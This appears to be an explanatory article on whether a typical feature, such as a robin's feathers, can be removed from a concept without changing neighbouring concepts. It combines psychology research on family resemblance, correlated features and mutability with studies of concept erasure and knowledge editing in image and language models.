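# Can a typical feature be removed from a learned concept without changing neighbouring concepts?

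## What does it mean to cut a feature from a concept?

People who know what a robin is know that it has feathers, a beak, wings and a red breast, and that it flies, chirps and lays eggs. Suppose someone could remove the feathers from that knowledge and leave the rest alone, so that a robin became a small chirping bird with bare skin. (Even this would affect another feature, because the red of the breast is the colour of its feathers.) What should then happen to the concept of a sparrow, which is much like a robin and also has feathers? What should happen to the concept of an ostrich, which has feathers but is otherwise not much like a robin, or to the broader concept of a bird, which includes all three?

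Psychologists have studied such questions about human concepts since the 1970s. Engineers now face similar questions when they change what a trained AI model has learned about a particular thing and need to know what else the change affects.

### Concepts, features and prototypes

A *concept* is what a person or a model has learned about a kind of thing, such as robins. The *category* is the set of things themselves, in this case the actual birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) reserves "concept" for the mental symbol that stands for the kind, and uses "conception" for the information that comes with it. Editing a concept means changing this information. A *feature*, or attribute, is a property that a concept assigns to its members, such as having feathers.

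The traditional view was that a concept is a definition, a list of features that every member must have and that together settle membership. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology textbook chapter, gives a counterexample: if a dog is defined as a four-legged animal that barks, a dog that has lost a leg or its bark fails the definition but still counts as a dog. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for universal features by having 400 students list the attributes of 120 everyday items, twenty each from furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In four of these categories a single attribute held for all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even a universal attribute could fail to distinguish its category from others. People eat all fruit, for example, but they also eat many other things. Most of the structure lay in attributes that only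 some members had.

A *typical feature* is one that most members of a category have but that membership does not require. Feathers are an extreme case because practically every robin has them, but a plucked robin is still a robin. Other features are less dispensable. *Mutability, Conceptual Transformation, and Context* (Love, 1996) contrasts a robin without a red breast, which could still be a robin, with one without bones, which probably could not.

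A *prototype* is a summary of a category made of its typical features, weighted by importance. In Noba's example of the bird prototype, wings and feathers have high weights, eating worms has a lower one, and living in Antarctica has a very low but nonzero weight because some birds live there. *Typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Robins and sparrows are highly typical birds, while ostriches and penguins are clearly birds but poor examples.

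Feathers matter to this question because so many concepts share them. *Category validity* is the probability that a thing has a feature, given that it belongs to the category. For feathers and robins, it is close to one. *Cue validity* is the probability that a thing belongs to the category, given that it has the feature. For feathers and robins, it is low, because sparrows and ostriches also have feathers. Sloman, Love and Ahn (1997), in *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence*, asked people to estimate cue validity for 41 features of robins, apples, chairs and acoustic guitars. The highest average was 34 percent, for a red breast as a sign of a robin. A *distinctive feature* is one that few other concepts share, such as a zebra's stripes among hoofed animals. A robin's red breast is fairly distinctive by that standard, but its feathers are not distinctive at all.

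Some features also occur together more often than chance, as feathers, beaks and wings do in animals. Psychologists call these *correlated features*. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, describe clusters of them as part of the consensus view of how categories cohere. A learner that has picked up such a cluster may not have stored its features separately, so cutting one may affect the others.

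A *neighbour* is a different concept that is similar to the edited one. Sparrow is a close neighbour of robin and ostrich a more distant one. Bird is a parent of robin, not a neighbour, because every robin is a bird.

Removing feathers from the concept of a robin means making robins a kind of animal that does not have feathers. Sloman and colleagues point out that people can easily imagine a bird that someone has plucked, but find it much harder to imagine an adult bird that never grew feathers, which is what this edit requires. They use *mutability* to mean how easily people can imagine an object without a feature while leaving the rest of the concept intact. When they ranked fourteen features of robins from least to most mutable, having feathers came fourth, behind having a beak, having wings and eating. The opening example is therefore a harder case than removing nest-building or eating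 worms.

### What it means to edit a model

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of those in the editing studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided at each step by the prompt, until an image is left. Developers train text-to-image models on enormous numbers of captioned pictures from the web, from which the models acquire what Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call implicit assumptions. For example, if a user asks for roses without naming a colour, the roses come out red.

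A language model is a large neural network trained on text to produce sensible text. In training, it also acquires general knowledge, such as the fact that robins lay eggs. *RippleBench* (2025), a set of tests for the side effects of changing such models, treats a concept simply as a set of facts.

Both kinds of model spread what they have learned over a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and the same parameters serve many concepts. Neither kind has a separate entry for robin that lists feathers. Editing a model means changing what it produces about a chosen subject after training, without retraining it from scratch. Some methods change the parameters, and others alter the signal from the prompt while the model runs. In both cases, the test is the model's output. An edit has removed feathers from the model's concept of robin if the prompt "a robin" produces a featherless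 robin, whether on a branch, in a nest or in a watercolour.

People have practical reasons to edit what a model has learned. According to *VisualErase* (2026), image models can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit material because nobody can filter web-scale training data completely. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls removing concepts from models already in use a practical requirement. Orgad and colleagues considered milder corrections, such as updating a celebrity's hairstyle or raising the share of women in images generated for "a photo of a CEO", which was only 4 percent in their sample.

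Whoever makes such an edit will naturally check the concept they edited, but damage to neighbouring concepts is easier to miss, and users find it later. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods in *Erasing More Than Intended?* and concluded that many were not ready for real-world use, largely because they damaged related concepts. More than a year later, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen methods in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* and found none that scored high on both removing the target and preserving the concepts around it.

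### Four different operations

Researchers use words like "erase", "unlearn" and "edit" loosely, to cover at least four operations. The right outcome for the sparrow depends on the operation.

| Operation | Applied to the robin | What should happen to the sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature from one concept | Robins have no feathers | It keeps its feathers |
| Remove a feature from every concept | Nothing has feathers | It loses its feathers too |
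| Erase a whole concept | The model no longer produces robins | It stays as it was |
| Replace one fact with another | Robins have blue breasts | It stays as it was |

Studies of image models mostly test *concept erasure*, which means changing a model so that it no longer generates a whole concept, such as horses or a given painter's style. Studies of language models mostly replace facts through *knowledge editing*, which changes a model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen subject, for example that a particular mountain is in South America. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) observed that knowledge editing had concentrated on individual instances, and built a benchmark called ConceptEdit to test changes to general concepts. But ConceptEdit replaces a concept's entire definition with that of another concept, which is a much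 larger change than removing one feature.

Few studies remove a single typical feature from a single concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) covers removing an artistic style from every object and removing it from only one, and describes the latter as needing finer selectivity. However, an artistic style is not part of what people know about an object such as a cat. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, include the erasure of "red car", which removes one colour from one object, but cars are not typically red. Orgad and colleagues come closest. They made roses blue and dogs green by default, which changes a typical property of one concept but replaces the original colour rather than removing colour altogether.

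Evidence about erasing a whole concept may not carry over to cutting one feature, because erasure may leave shared features intact. *VisualErase* describes many erasure methods as redirecting the prompt toward some other concept. Such a method could stop the word "robin" from producing robins without changing what the model has learned about feathers. Cutting the feathers might then disturb sparrows more than erasing the robin would.

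### Relational change and collateral change

Suppose the robin edit works perfectly, so that robins lose their feathers and every other bird keeps its features. The sparrow becomes less similar to the robin, because the two share one fewer feature. The robin also fits the bird prototype less well, which narrows the gap in typicality between it and the ostrich. Rosch and Mervis scored an item by how many other members of its category share its attributes, so a featherless robin would also slightly lower the score of every other feathered bird.

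These are cases of *relational change*, in which the edit changes a neighbour's similarity or typicality but not its own features. *Collateral change* is an unintended change in the neighbour's own features or in the model's ability to produce the neighbour. If the prompt "a sparrow" now yields a bald sparrow or a grey smear, the edit has caused collateral change.

The *specificity* of an edit is the degree to which it leaves everything outside its target unchanged. If the target is the robin, a change in the likeness between a robin and a sparrow is not a failure of specificity, because that likeness depends partly on the robin. Altering the robin changes the likeness unless the sparrow is altered to match, which is the damage the editor wants to avoid. A fair test therefore asks about the sparrow on its own. The answer to whether a sparrow is more like a robin or a bat may rightly change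 after the edit.

What should happen to the concept of bird depends on how a mind or a model stores it. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of the category, and that summary could stay the same when the concept of robin changes. Exemplar theory holds instead that the concept of bird consists of remembered birds, with no summary. On that view, if the remembered robins lose their feathers, bird becomes a little less feathery without any further edit. OECS reports that researchers now accept that both kinds of information play a role, so the human case does not give a single right answer for what should happen to bird.

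Orgad and colleagues measured specificity by writing, for each edit, five prompts for similar things that ought not to change. After "a dog" became "a green dog", for example, the cat, bunny, hyena, fox and wolf should have kept their usual colours. They used a second model, which matches images with text, to classify each picture as ordinary or altered. Before any edit, 90.1 percent of the pictures passed as ordinary, so an edit with no side effects would score about 90 percent. After the edits, 68.3 percent passed. The drop of about 22 points is collateral change from edits that each altered only one property.

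A score with the same name can be a much weaker test. ConceptEdit's locality metric, which other papers call specificity, also counts how often answers outside the target stay the same, but it draws the outside concepts at random from those unrelated to the edit. A method could therefore pass easily and still damage a neighbouring concept such as the sparrow.

Collateral change can also occur inside a single picture. Dai and colleagues describe erasing "car" and then asking for a blue car next to a dog. The car disappears, and the dog turns blue. This is *attribute leakage*, in which an attribute meant for one object appears on another. A common explanation for damage to neighbours in general is *entanglement*, which means that the model's internal representations of two concepts overlap, so changing one also changes the other.

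An edit can require changes to a neighbour's own features, and these changes are neither relational nor collateral. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of moving Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum's country then has to change too. Removing feathers from the robin requires no such change to the sparrow, because whether robins have feathers implies nothing about what sparrows have.

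### Why a vanished labrador is not damage

Subtypes of the edited concept count as part of it, not as its neighbours. If someone erases "dog" from an image model, labradors should disappear as well, since a model that still draws labradors still draws dogs. Saha and colleagues define their erase set as the target and all its children in a hierarchy of concepts, so erasing "vehicle" must also erase cars and red cars. Their preserve set contains everything else. Dai and colleagues likewise treat it as an error if a poodle survives the erasure of "mammal". Synonyms and near-synonyms should also be erased. When Amara and colleagues erase "cat", kittens and tabbies should disappear while tigers and cheetahs stay.

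Sibling concepts count as neighbours. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes an experiment meant to erase the English springer, clumber spaniel and border collie while preserving the chihuahua and Tibetan mastiff. The chihuahua is therefore a neighbour of the border collie, but it would be part of the target if the concept to be erased were dog.

The same rule applies to single features. When Orgad and colleagues edited the concept dog to be green, they expected bulldogs and chihuahuas to turn green too, and counted it as a success when they did. Likewise, a featherless sparrow is the correct result of removing feathers from bird, but it is collateral change if the edit was to robin, because a sparrow is a bird and not a robin.

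Not every study draws the line between a concept and its neighbours here, and the results depend on where it is drawn. Wang and colleagues chose neighbours by how close they lie inside the model, so dog's neighbours included puppy and labrador, and horse's included mare and foal as well as donkey. Under STEREO, the most destructive of their thirteen methods, neighbour preservation for dog fell to 1.8, where the unedited model scores 100. Part of that drop is the intended effect of erasing dog, since puppies and labradors are dogs. Their estimate of how much of horse overlaps with its neighbours has the same weakness. Mare alone brings it to 0.78, pony raises it to 0.81, and five more neighbours add nothing, so the figure cannot show how much of the overlap is with donkey. Erasing horse with STEREO did, however, visibly degrade the model's images of donkeys.

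How much change to neighbouring concepts is acceptable can also depend on the editor's purpose. For removing a whole cluster of related knowledge from a language model, *RippleBench* gives the agreed goal as a large loss of knowledge close to the target and a small loss far away, so some harm to near neighbours is wanted. Someone who wants to remove only the feathers from the concept of a robin needs the concept of a sparrow to stay intact, so that is the first thing to check.

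## How do typical features link neighbouring concepts in human categories?

People's concepts of robin and sparrow are not entirely separate, because a robin counts as a good example of a bird largely for the features it shares with sparrows and other birds. Rosch and Mervis found a way to measure this dependence, which can be used to work out how the sparrow's typicality as a bird should change when the robin loses a feature. The measure is much less informative about whether a bird's features depend on one another, so that removing one affects the rest.

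### The family resemblance score

Rosch and Mervis took their idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word refers to need not all have something in common. They may resemble one another as members of a family do, each sharing something with some of the others. To test this on everyday categories, Rosch and Mervis gave each student the names of six items, one from each category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Twenty students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that were obviously true but that nobody had listed.

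Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. They then ranked the items by this score and compared the order with an earlier typicality ranking, based on other people's ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

The two orders were nearly the same. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Students credited most items in a category with about the same number of attributes, but few other items shared the attributes of the atypical ones. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the figures were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people so often insist that all members of a category must have a lot in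 common because they are thinking of the best examples.

Typical items also have the most close neighbours. For five of the six categories, fifteen people per category rated the similarity of every pair of items, and a scaling program turned the ratings into a map on which similar items lay close together. The higher an item's family resemblance score, the closer it lay to the centre of the map, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95.

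Rosch and Mervis also expected typical members to share little with other categories. They could not test this directly for furniture or vehicles, because people gave no consistent answer when asked what a thing might be if it was not furniture. They turned to narrower categories, using fifteen pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Pictures with higher family resemblance were again judged more typical, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. They also collected attributes of the categories closest to chairs (sofas, stools and cushions) and to cars (trucks, buses and motorcycles). The more attributes a picture shared with these neighbouring categories, the less typical people had judged it, with a correlation of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

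### What happens to the other birds

In an example with five birds, all five have feathers, three (the robin, sparrow and eagle) fly, and two (the robin and sparrow) sing. Each feature's weight is the number of birds that have it, so feathers have a weight of 5, flying 3 and singing 2. The robin has all three features, so its score is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.

| Bird | Features | Score at the start | If robins do not fly | If robins have no feathers |
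|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Feathers, flies, sings | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Sparrow | Feathers, flies, sings | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Eagle | Feathers, flies | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ostrich | Feathers | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Penguin | Feathers | 5 | 5 | 4 |

When the robin stops flying, only two birds still fly, so the weight of flying drops from 3 to 2. The robin loses all 3 points it had for flying. The sparrow and the eagle each lose 1 point although nobody edited them, which is called relational change. The ostrich and the penguin keep their scores because they never flew.

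In general, if *n* members of a category have a feature and one of them loses it, that member's score falls by *n* points and the score of each other member with the feature falls by 1. Removing feathers from the robin therefore lowers its score by 5 points and every other bird's score by 1.

The sparrow's score drops from 10 to 9 when the robin stops flying, but its rank does not fall, because it was tied with the robin for first place and is now first alone. Since Rosch and Mervis correlated ranks, their results give no reason to expect people to consider the sparrow a less typical bird after this edit and, if anything, suggest that it would become the best example of the five.

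Their results also leave open how much the neighbours change. An attribute shared by 19 items rather than 18 may not gain as much importance as one shared by 2 rather than 1, so Rosch and Mervis computed a second score from the natural logarithms of the weights. This score fitted the typicality ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.93, but the two scores predict different effects on neighbours. With the plain weights, the sparrow loses 1 point whichever of the robin's three features is removed. With logarithms, it loses 0.22 if the feature is feathers, 0.41 if it is flying and 0.69 if it is singing, because the sparrow is then the only singer left. In a category of twenty feathered birds, the loss from one featherless robin would be only 0.05. The logarithmic score therefore predicts that removing a very common feature from one concept will hardly affect the typicality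 of its neighbours, while removing a feature that only two concepts share will affect the other one noticeably.

This assumes that changing a category would change typicality along with the score. The studies of furniture and fruit cannot show this because they only measured existing categories. Rosch and Mervis came closer to testing it by inventing categories, each made of six strings of five letters or digits. In one kind of category, every string overlapped with the others in its category to the same degree. When the rival category used entirely different letters, learners found no string clearly more typical than another.

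A new group of students then learned this kind of category alongside a rival that did use some of its letters. One string, HPNWD, shared no letters with the rival, while 4KCTG shared all five. On a ranking where 6 was the most typical, the strings with the least overlap now averaged 5.3 and those with the most averaged 1.8. Learners also made more errors on the overlapping strings, 12.6 on average against 7.1. The strings had the same structure as before and only the neighbouring category was different, so how typical a member is can depend on what neighbouring categories contain. However, these students learned both categories from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether changing a neighbour affects a category people have already learned.

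Removing a feature from one concept also affects overlap with a rival category less than overlap within the category. For categories of letter strings, Rosch and Mervis counted a letter as shared with a rival category if at least one string in that category contained it. By this measure, a bat would still share flying with birds if flying were removed from the concept of a robin, because sparrows and eagles still fly.

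*Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* reports that later experiments with invented visual categories have repeatedly produced the same kind of typicality effects. Exemplar theory also explains these effects, so they do not prove that people store a prototype. The relational change in the five-bird example does not depend on a stored prototype either, since the score comes directly from the features of the individual birds.

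### Features that come in clusters

The family resemblance score adds up features separately, ignoring any link between having feathers and having wings. If people also store which features go together, a robin without feathers not only scores lower but also breaks a pattern that holds for nearly every other winged animal they know.

Malt and Smith (1984) tested whether correlations between features affect judgements of typicality. They collected lists of features, computed the correlation between each pair of features within a category, and added this information to the family resemblance score, according to *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning* (McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa, 1997). The predictions of typicality improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

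McRae and colleagues suspected that the task had hidden people's use of correlated features, because someone who has time to think about how typical a robin is can draw on all sorts of knowledge. The effect of correlated features might show up only in the first fraction of a second after a person reads a word, while its meaning is still forming.

The researchers asked 300 students to list features for the names of everyday things, with 30 students describing each. This gave usable lists for 190 concepts, from birds and fruit to tools and weapons. They kept the 1,242 features that at least five of the 30 students had listed for some concept. Among the 240 of these that occurred in three or more concepts, they found 1,190 correlated pairs. For flying and having feathers, for example, how often students listed one feature for a concept accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how often they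 listed the other.

The features of living things were much more tightly clustered than those of artifacts. About 11 percent of the feature pairs of living things were correlated, compared with 6 percent for artifacts. The average living thing had 33.4 correlated pairs and the average artifact 13.9, although they had about the same number of individual features (16.5 and 15.0). Fruit had 41 correlated pairs on average, birds 33, furniture 8 and tools 7. But weapons had 23, slightly more than vegetables, which had 21.

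McRae and colleagues attribute the difference to where the features come from. Animals that live in the same surroundings tend to have evolved the same sets of features, such as fur, padded feet and warm blood in a cold climate. A chair only needs to be good for sitting on, and its maker can paint it any colour. They add that people may pay more attention to the many features of an animal than to those of a tool, since people think of a tool mainly in terms of its use.

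To measure the effect on the speed of understanding, the researchers used priming, in which reading one word makes people quicker to respond to a related one. Participants saw a word, such as "eagle", for a fifth of a second. Almost immediately afterwards, they saw a second word, such as "hawk", and answered a question about it, such as whether it was animate. They took 760 milliseconds on average to answer when the first word was similar to the second, and 807 when it was dissimilar.

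McRae and colleagues then tested whether the features the two words shared could predict the size of this advantage for each word pair. For artifacts, overlap in separate features predicted 15 percent of the variance, and correlated feature pairs added almost nothing. For living things, separate features predicted 4 percent, which was not significant, and correlated feature pairs predicted 25 percent of the remaining variance.

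McRae and colleagues gave a concept a positive value for a correlated pair of features if it had both, and a negative value, as an exception to the pattern, if it had only one. Removing a feature can therefore turn a positive value negative. Thirteen students had written that eagles fly and sixteen that they have feathers, so the eagle's value for this pair was +29. Without feathers, its value would be −13. The ostrich is a real exception, with a value of −22, because 22 students listed its feathers and none wrote that it flies. When McRae and colleagues left the exceptions out of their calculation, the 25 percent for living things fell to 9 percent and was no longer significant. This evidence suggests that a featherless eagle would differ from a hawk by more than one missing feature, because every correlated pair that included feathers would now count against their similarity.

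The advantage of correlated features disappeared when people had time to think. Another 40 students rated the similarity of the same word pairs at their own pace. Individual features predicted their ratings, explaining 33 percent of the variance for artifacts and 12 percent for living things, but correlated pairs added nothing significant for either. The students seem to have used other knowledge as well. They rated cows and bulls as quite similar because they are the same animal, although their feature lists had little in common.

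In a further experiment, students read the name of a thing and then a single feature, and decided as fast as they could whether the feature was reasonably true of it. About as many students had listed being hunted as a feature of deer as of ducks. But being hunted is correlated with eleven other features of deer, including having hooves, antlers and fur and living in the woods, and with only four of ducks. Across 37 such comparisons, students confirmed features that were strongly correlated with the concept's other features faster than weakly correlated ones (820 versus 912 milliseconds) and with fewer errors (4.3 versus 13 percent).

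This pattern supports the view that a concept's features help bring each other to mind, at least for living things. But the priming result for living things rests on only 34 pairs of words, and the contrast between fast and slow tasks is not clear-cut. When students had time to rate how typical each feature was of its concept, they still rated the strongly correlated features higher, at 7.2 against 6.6 on a nine-point scale. McRae and colleagues attribute this mainly to the concepts in the strongly correlated group, which happened to be more typical of their categories.

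One proposed mechanism is a network in which each unit stands for one feature and the connections between units record which features occur together. When the network receives a word, it first produces a rough pattern of features. The connections then correct the pattern over several steps until it settles into one that the network has learned. For example, if the units for wings and a beak are active, they tend to activate the unit for feathers too. Researchers have also used networks with related designs to simulate the effects of brain damage.

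In a network like this, removing feathers from the robin might not last, because the robin's remaining features would tend to bring them back. An editor could prevent that by weakening the connection between wings and feathers, but the network has only one such connection, which robins share with sparrows, eagles and ostriches. Weakening it would make the other birds' feathers slower to appear or less certain, which is collateral change. McRae and colleagues did not test this with people, and it would apply to human concepts only if human memory works in a similar way.

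### Why features may be more separate than they look

There is also good evidence on the other side. The simplest is that the family resemblance score, which treats every feature as independent, reproduces the order of typicality almost perfectly in some categories. For weapons, the correlation between the score and typicality is 0.94, which leaves little to be explained by information about pairs of features.

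People can also ignore overall likeness when they make up their own categories. Medin and colleagues asked students to divide ten drawings of imaginary animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. The animals differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length, and were designed so that students could sort them by family resemblance into two groups, each built around a prototype. Every student instead sorted by a single feature, for example by separating the four-legged animals from the eight-legged ones.

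Medin and colleagues tried several ways to stop students from sorting the animals by a single feature. They added more features, told students to use all the properties, and described the animals as two groups of genetic relatives. In one version, they labelled the two prototypes as the animals best adapted to their habitats. Almost everyone still sorted by one feature. When the researchers gave each feature three values, so that no single feature would divide the animals neatly, some students measured tiny differences between medium-length tails so that they could keep using one feature.

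Students did sort differently when they could see a reason for features to go together. In one experiment, they sorted descriptions of hypothetical diseases in which two pairs of symptoms were perfectly correlated. One pair was easy to connect, such as earache and dizziness, which an ear infection could cause together, while the other was not, such as a sore throat and a skin rash. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the pair that was easy to connect, 7 by the other pair and 4 by a single symptom. With descriptions of animals, 16 of 24 sorted by the pair that made sense together, such as being brightly coloured and poisonous. The two pairs were equally correlated, so correlation alone cannot explain the preference.

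A common theme had a similar effect on the sorting of whole animals. Medin and colleagues drew animals with features such as feathers or hair, beaks or mouths, and large or small bodies, and told 24 students that half of the animals could fly. Nine students made family resemblance groups and explained their choices by what would help an animal fly. Fourteen still sorted by one feature, most often feathers against hair.

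These results concern how people form new categories, so they do not show that people store their concepts of robins and sparrows as lists of unconnected features. They do suggest that counting how often features occur together is not enough to predict what removing one will change. People understand a causal connection between feathers and flying, but not between a robin's red breast and its egg-laying, even though every ordinary concept of a robin includes both. Such dependencies also affect how easily people can imagine an object without one of its features.

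The correlations people can learn between features also depend on which animals they compare. Across all the animals someone knows, feathers and beaks are strongly correlated, because birds have both and mammals generally have neither. Among birds alone, there is no such correlation to learn, because nearly all birds have both. In the five-bird example, however, flying and singing are correlated even within the category, because both singers fly and neither flightless bird sings.

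People often miss correlations of this second kind. Those who learn a category by sorting examples into it generally learn little about which features go together within it, while those who learn by guessing examples' missing features do learn this. The difference is plausible, since someone telling birds from mammals only needs to check for feathers, whereas someone guessing whether an unfamiliar bird sings benefits from knowing that it flies. Murphy and Ross (2010) also found that people used such correlations to judge an object's properties.

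Models that assume independent features also have trouble with feature inference. A leading example is the psychologist John Anderson's rational model, which the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* explains with racing cars. Suppose every Ferrari is red and one Lotus in ten is. If a car is equally likely to be either, the model averages the two probabilities and predicts a 55 percent chance that the car is red. The model fits people's actual guesses poorly, which the psychologists Konovalova and Le Mens attributed to its assumption that features are uncorrelated within a category. Connections between features therefore seem to matter when people infer a feature, even if people can sort or rate without them.

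### How a new property spreads

So far, the sparrow has changed only in its likeness to the robin or its place among birds, but its own features can also change in someone's mind. People who learn that one kind of animal has a property often conclude that similar animals have it too. Rips (1975) studied how far people extend such conclusions when the first animal is typical of its category and when it is not.

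*Memory, reasoning, and categorization* reports that people extend a new feature more readily from typical animals than from atypical ones, and more readily between similar animals. For example, people who learn that robins carry a newly discovered enzyme are more likely to expect it in other birds than people who learn the same thing about ostriches. Family resemblance may explain this, because a robin shares more of its features with other birds and is therefore better evidence of what they are like.

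The review also describes a study that closely links this kind of inference to categorisation. Preschool children saw a picture of an animal and pictures of two others, one with the same name but a different appearance and one with a different name but a similar appearance. Some children chose which of the two was the same kind of animal as the first, and others chose which shared a newly discovered property with it. Across the sets of pictures, the two groups' choices correlated at 0.97.

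This predicts a possible collateral change to the concept of a sparrow that the family resemblance score does not capture. Someone who learns that robins have no feathers may begin to doubt that sparrows have any, and the doubt should be stronger than if they had learned the same about ostriches. But the studies of induction used properties that people knew nothing about beforehand, and most people have seen plenty of sparrows. Because they already know that sparrows have feathers, they should be much less likely to extend the claim about feathers from robins to sparrows than a claim about an unfamiliar enzyme.

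Coley, Shafto and colleagues argue in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* that people who know more about a subject base these inferences on causal and ecological connections as well as similarity, and can switch between them. If so, what people infer from a robin without feathers would depend on why they think the feathers are missing. Someone who blames an inherited defect has little reason to think differently about sparrows, but someone who blames a mite that lives in nests might expect bald sparrows too. Someone who knows that hawks eat robins might also worry that the hawks will be affected.

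## What else changes when people imagine an object without one of its features?

Anyone who imagines a robin without wings must also imagine it unable to fly, but imagining it with a brown breast instead of a red one requires no other change. Sloman and colleagues call a feature less mutable when it is harder to imagine away, so wings are less mutable than a red breast. Their study of mutability is the closest equivalent to a feature edit in research on people. They argue that a feature is harder to imagine away when other features depend on it. Their data also suggest that how common the feature is matters, and a later study of clinicians suggests this much more strongly.

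### Which features people can do without

Students rated all 41 features of robins, apples, chairs and guitars in ten ways. The table shows what each rating measured, with "apples grow on trees" as the example feature. It also shows how closely each rating followed the ease of imagining the object without the feature, across all 41 features.

| Rating | Question | Correlation with ease of imagining |
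|---|---|---|
| Ease of imagining | How easy is it to imagine a real apple that does not grow on trees? | – |
| Surprise | How surprising would such an apple be? | −0.88 |
| Goodness of example | How good an example of an apple would it be? | 0.87 |
| Similarity to an ideal | How much would it resemble an ideal apple? | 0.79 |
| Naming | Would people still call it an apple? | 0.84 |
| Variability | What share of apples grow on trees? (converted, as explained below) | 0.66 |
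| Cue validity | What share of the things that grow on trees are apples? | −0.04 |
| Inferential potency | If something grows on trees, how many of an apple's features does it probably have? | −0.23 |
| Prominence | How much does growing on trees stand out when you think of apples? | −0.31 |
| Availability | Yes or no, as fast as possible: do apples grow on trees? | −0.09 |

A separate group of 20 to 30 students gave each kind of rating, except that one group rated both prominence and cue validity. Agreement between answers to the different questions about a missing feature therefore cannot come from the same people repeating themselves.

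The features ranked in nearly the same order on all five questions about an object with a missing feature. Correlations between the questions ranged in size from 0.79 to 0.91, and those involving surprise were negative. In a combined ranking, the hardest feature to remove from a chair was its seat and the easiest was its comfort. For apples, the hardest was growing on trees and the easiest was sweetness.

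Variability is the extent to which members of a category differ in a feature. Sloman and colleagues calculated it from the estimated percentages. It is highest when half the members have the feature and zero when all or none do. Its correlations with answers to the missing-feature questions ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. Features that nearly every member has, which are the most typical ones, therefore tend to be the hardest to imagine missing. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in ease of imagining, and for guitars alone the correlation was only 0.23.

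How well a feature identifies its category had almost no bearing on how easily people could remove it. A red breast was the best identifying feature of all 41, yet it came only eighth among the robin's fourteen features. The relationship differed between categories. The features that best identified chairs were harder to imagine away (a correlation of −0.74), while those that best identified robins were somewhat easier (0.33). These two correlations are rough because they rest on only nine features for chairs and fourteen for robins.

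Being alive ranked as the second-easiest feature to remove from a robin, though it should be one of the hardest. Sloman and colleagues had told students to think only of real robins, yet some seem to have imagined a toy or a decomposing bird. Those students had switched to a different concept that never included being alive, rather than removing that feature from their concept of a robin.

### A model of what depends on what

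Sloman and colleagues propose that a feature is central to a concept, and therefore hard to remove, to the extent that other central features depend on it. Since each feature's centrality depends on that of others, their model calculates the values in repeated steps. Every feature starts at 0.5, and each step applies the same formula:

new *c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is the current centrality of feature *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is how strongly feature *j* depends on feature *i*. To update the centrality of wings, for example, the model multiplies the centrality of each feature that depends on wings by the strength of that dependence, then adds up the results.

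Suppose a robin has only three features: wings, flying and nesting in trees. Flying depends on wings, and nesting in trees depends on flying, each with a strength of 2. Nothing depends on nesting in trees.

| Feature | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Flies | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Nests in trees | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After the first step, wings and flying have equal scores because one feature depends on each. Wings score higher after the second step because flying, which depends on them, supports another feature. A third step would reduce the score for wings to zero too, so a simple chain like this one never settles on useful scores. The model needs loops, in which features depend on one another directly or through other features. Loops can arise in practice because the model averages judgements from several people,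 who may disagree about which of two features depends on the other.

To measure the dependencies, Sloman and colleagues showed another 20 students all the features of a category and asked them to draw arrows from each feature to any that it depended on. The colour of an arrow showed the strength of the dependency, from 1 to 3. The model used only these arrows to predict how hard each feature would be to imagine away. The rank correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.92 for chairs and about 0.6 for each of the other three categories. Averaged across categories, the correlations for the four main measures of mutability ranged from 0.61 to 0.77. Some individual correlations were much lower. For robins, the correlation between the model's order and how good an example people considered the altered bird was 0.15.

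The model did worse in every category when it ignored the direction of the arrows, with correlations of only 0.15 for robins and 0.23 for guitars. The evidence that the repeated steps help is weaker. A version that just added up the arrows pointing to each feature did worse in three categories but better for robins, and the differences were not statistically significant.

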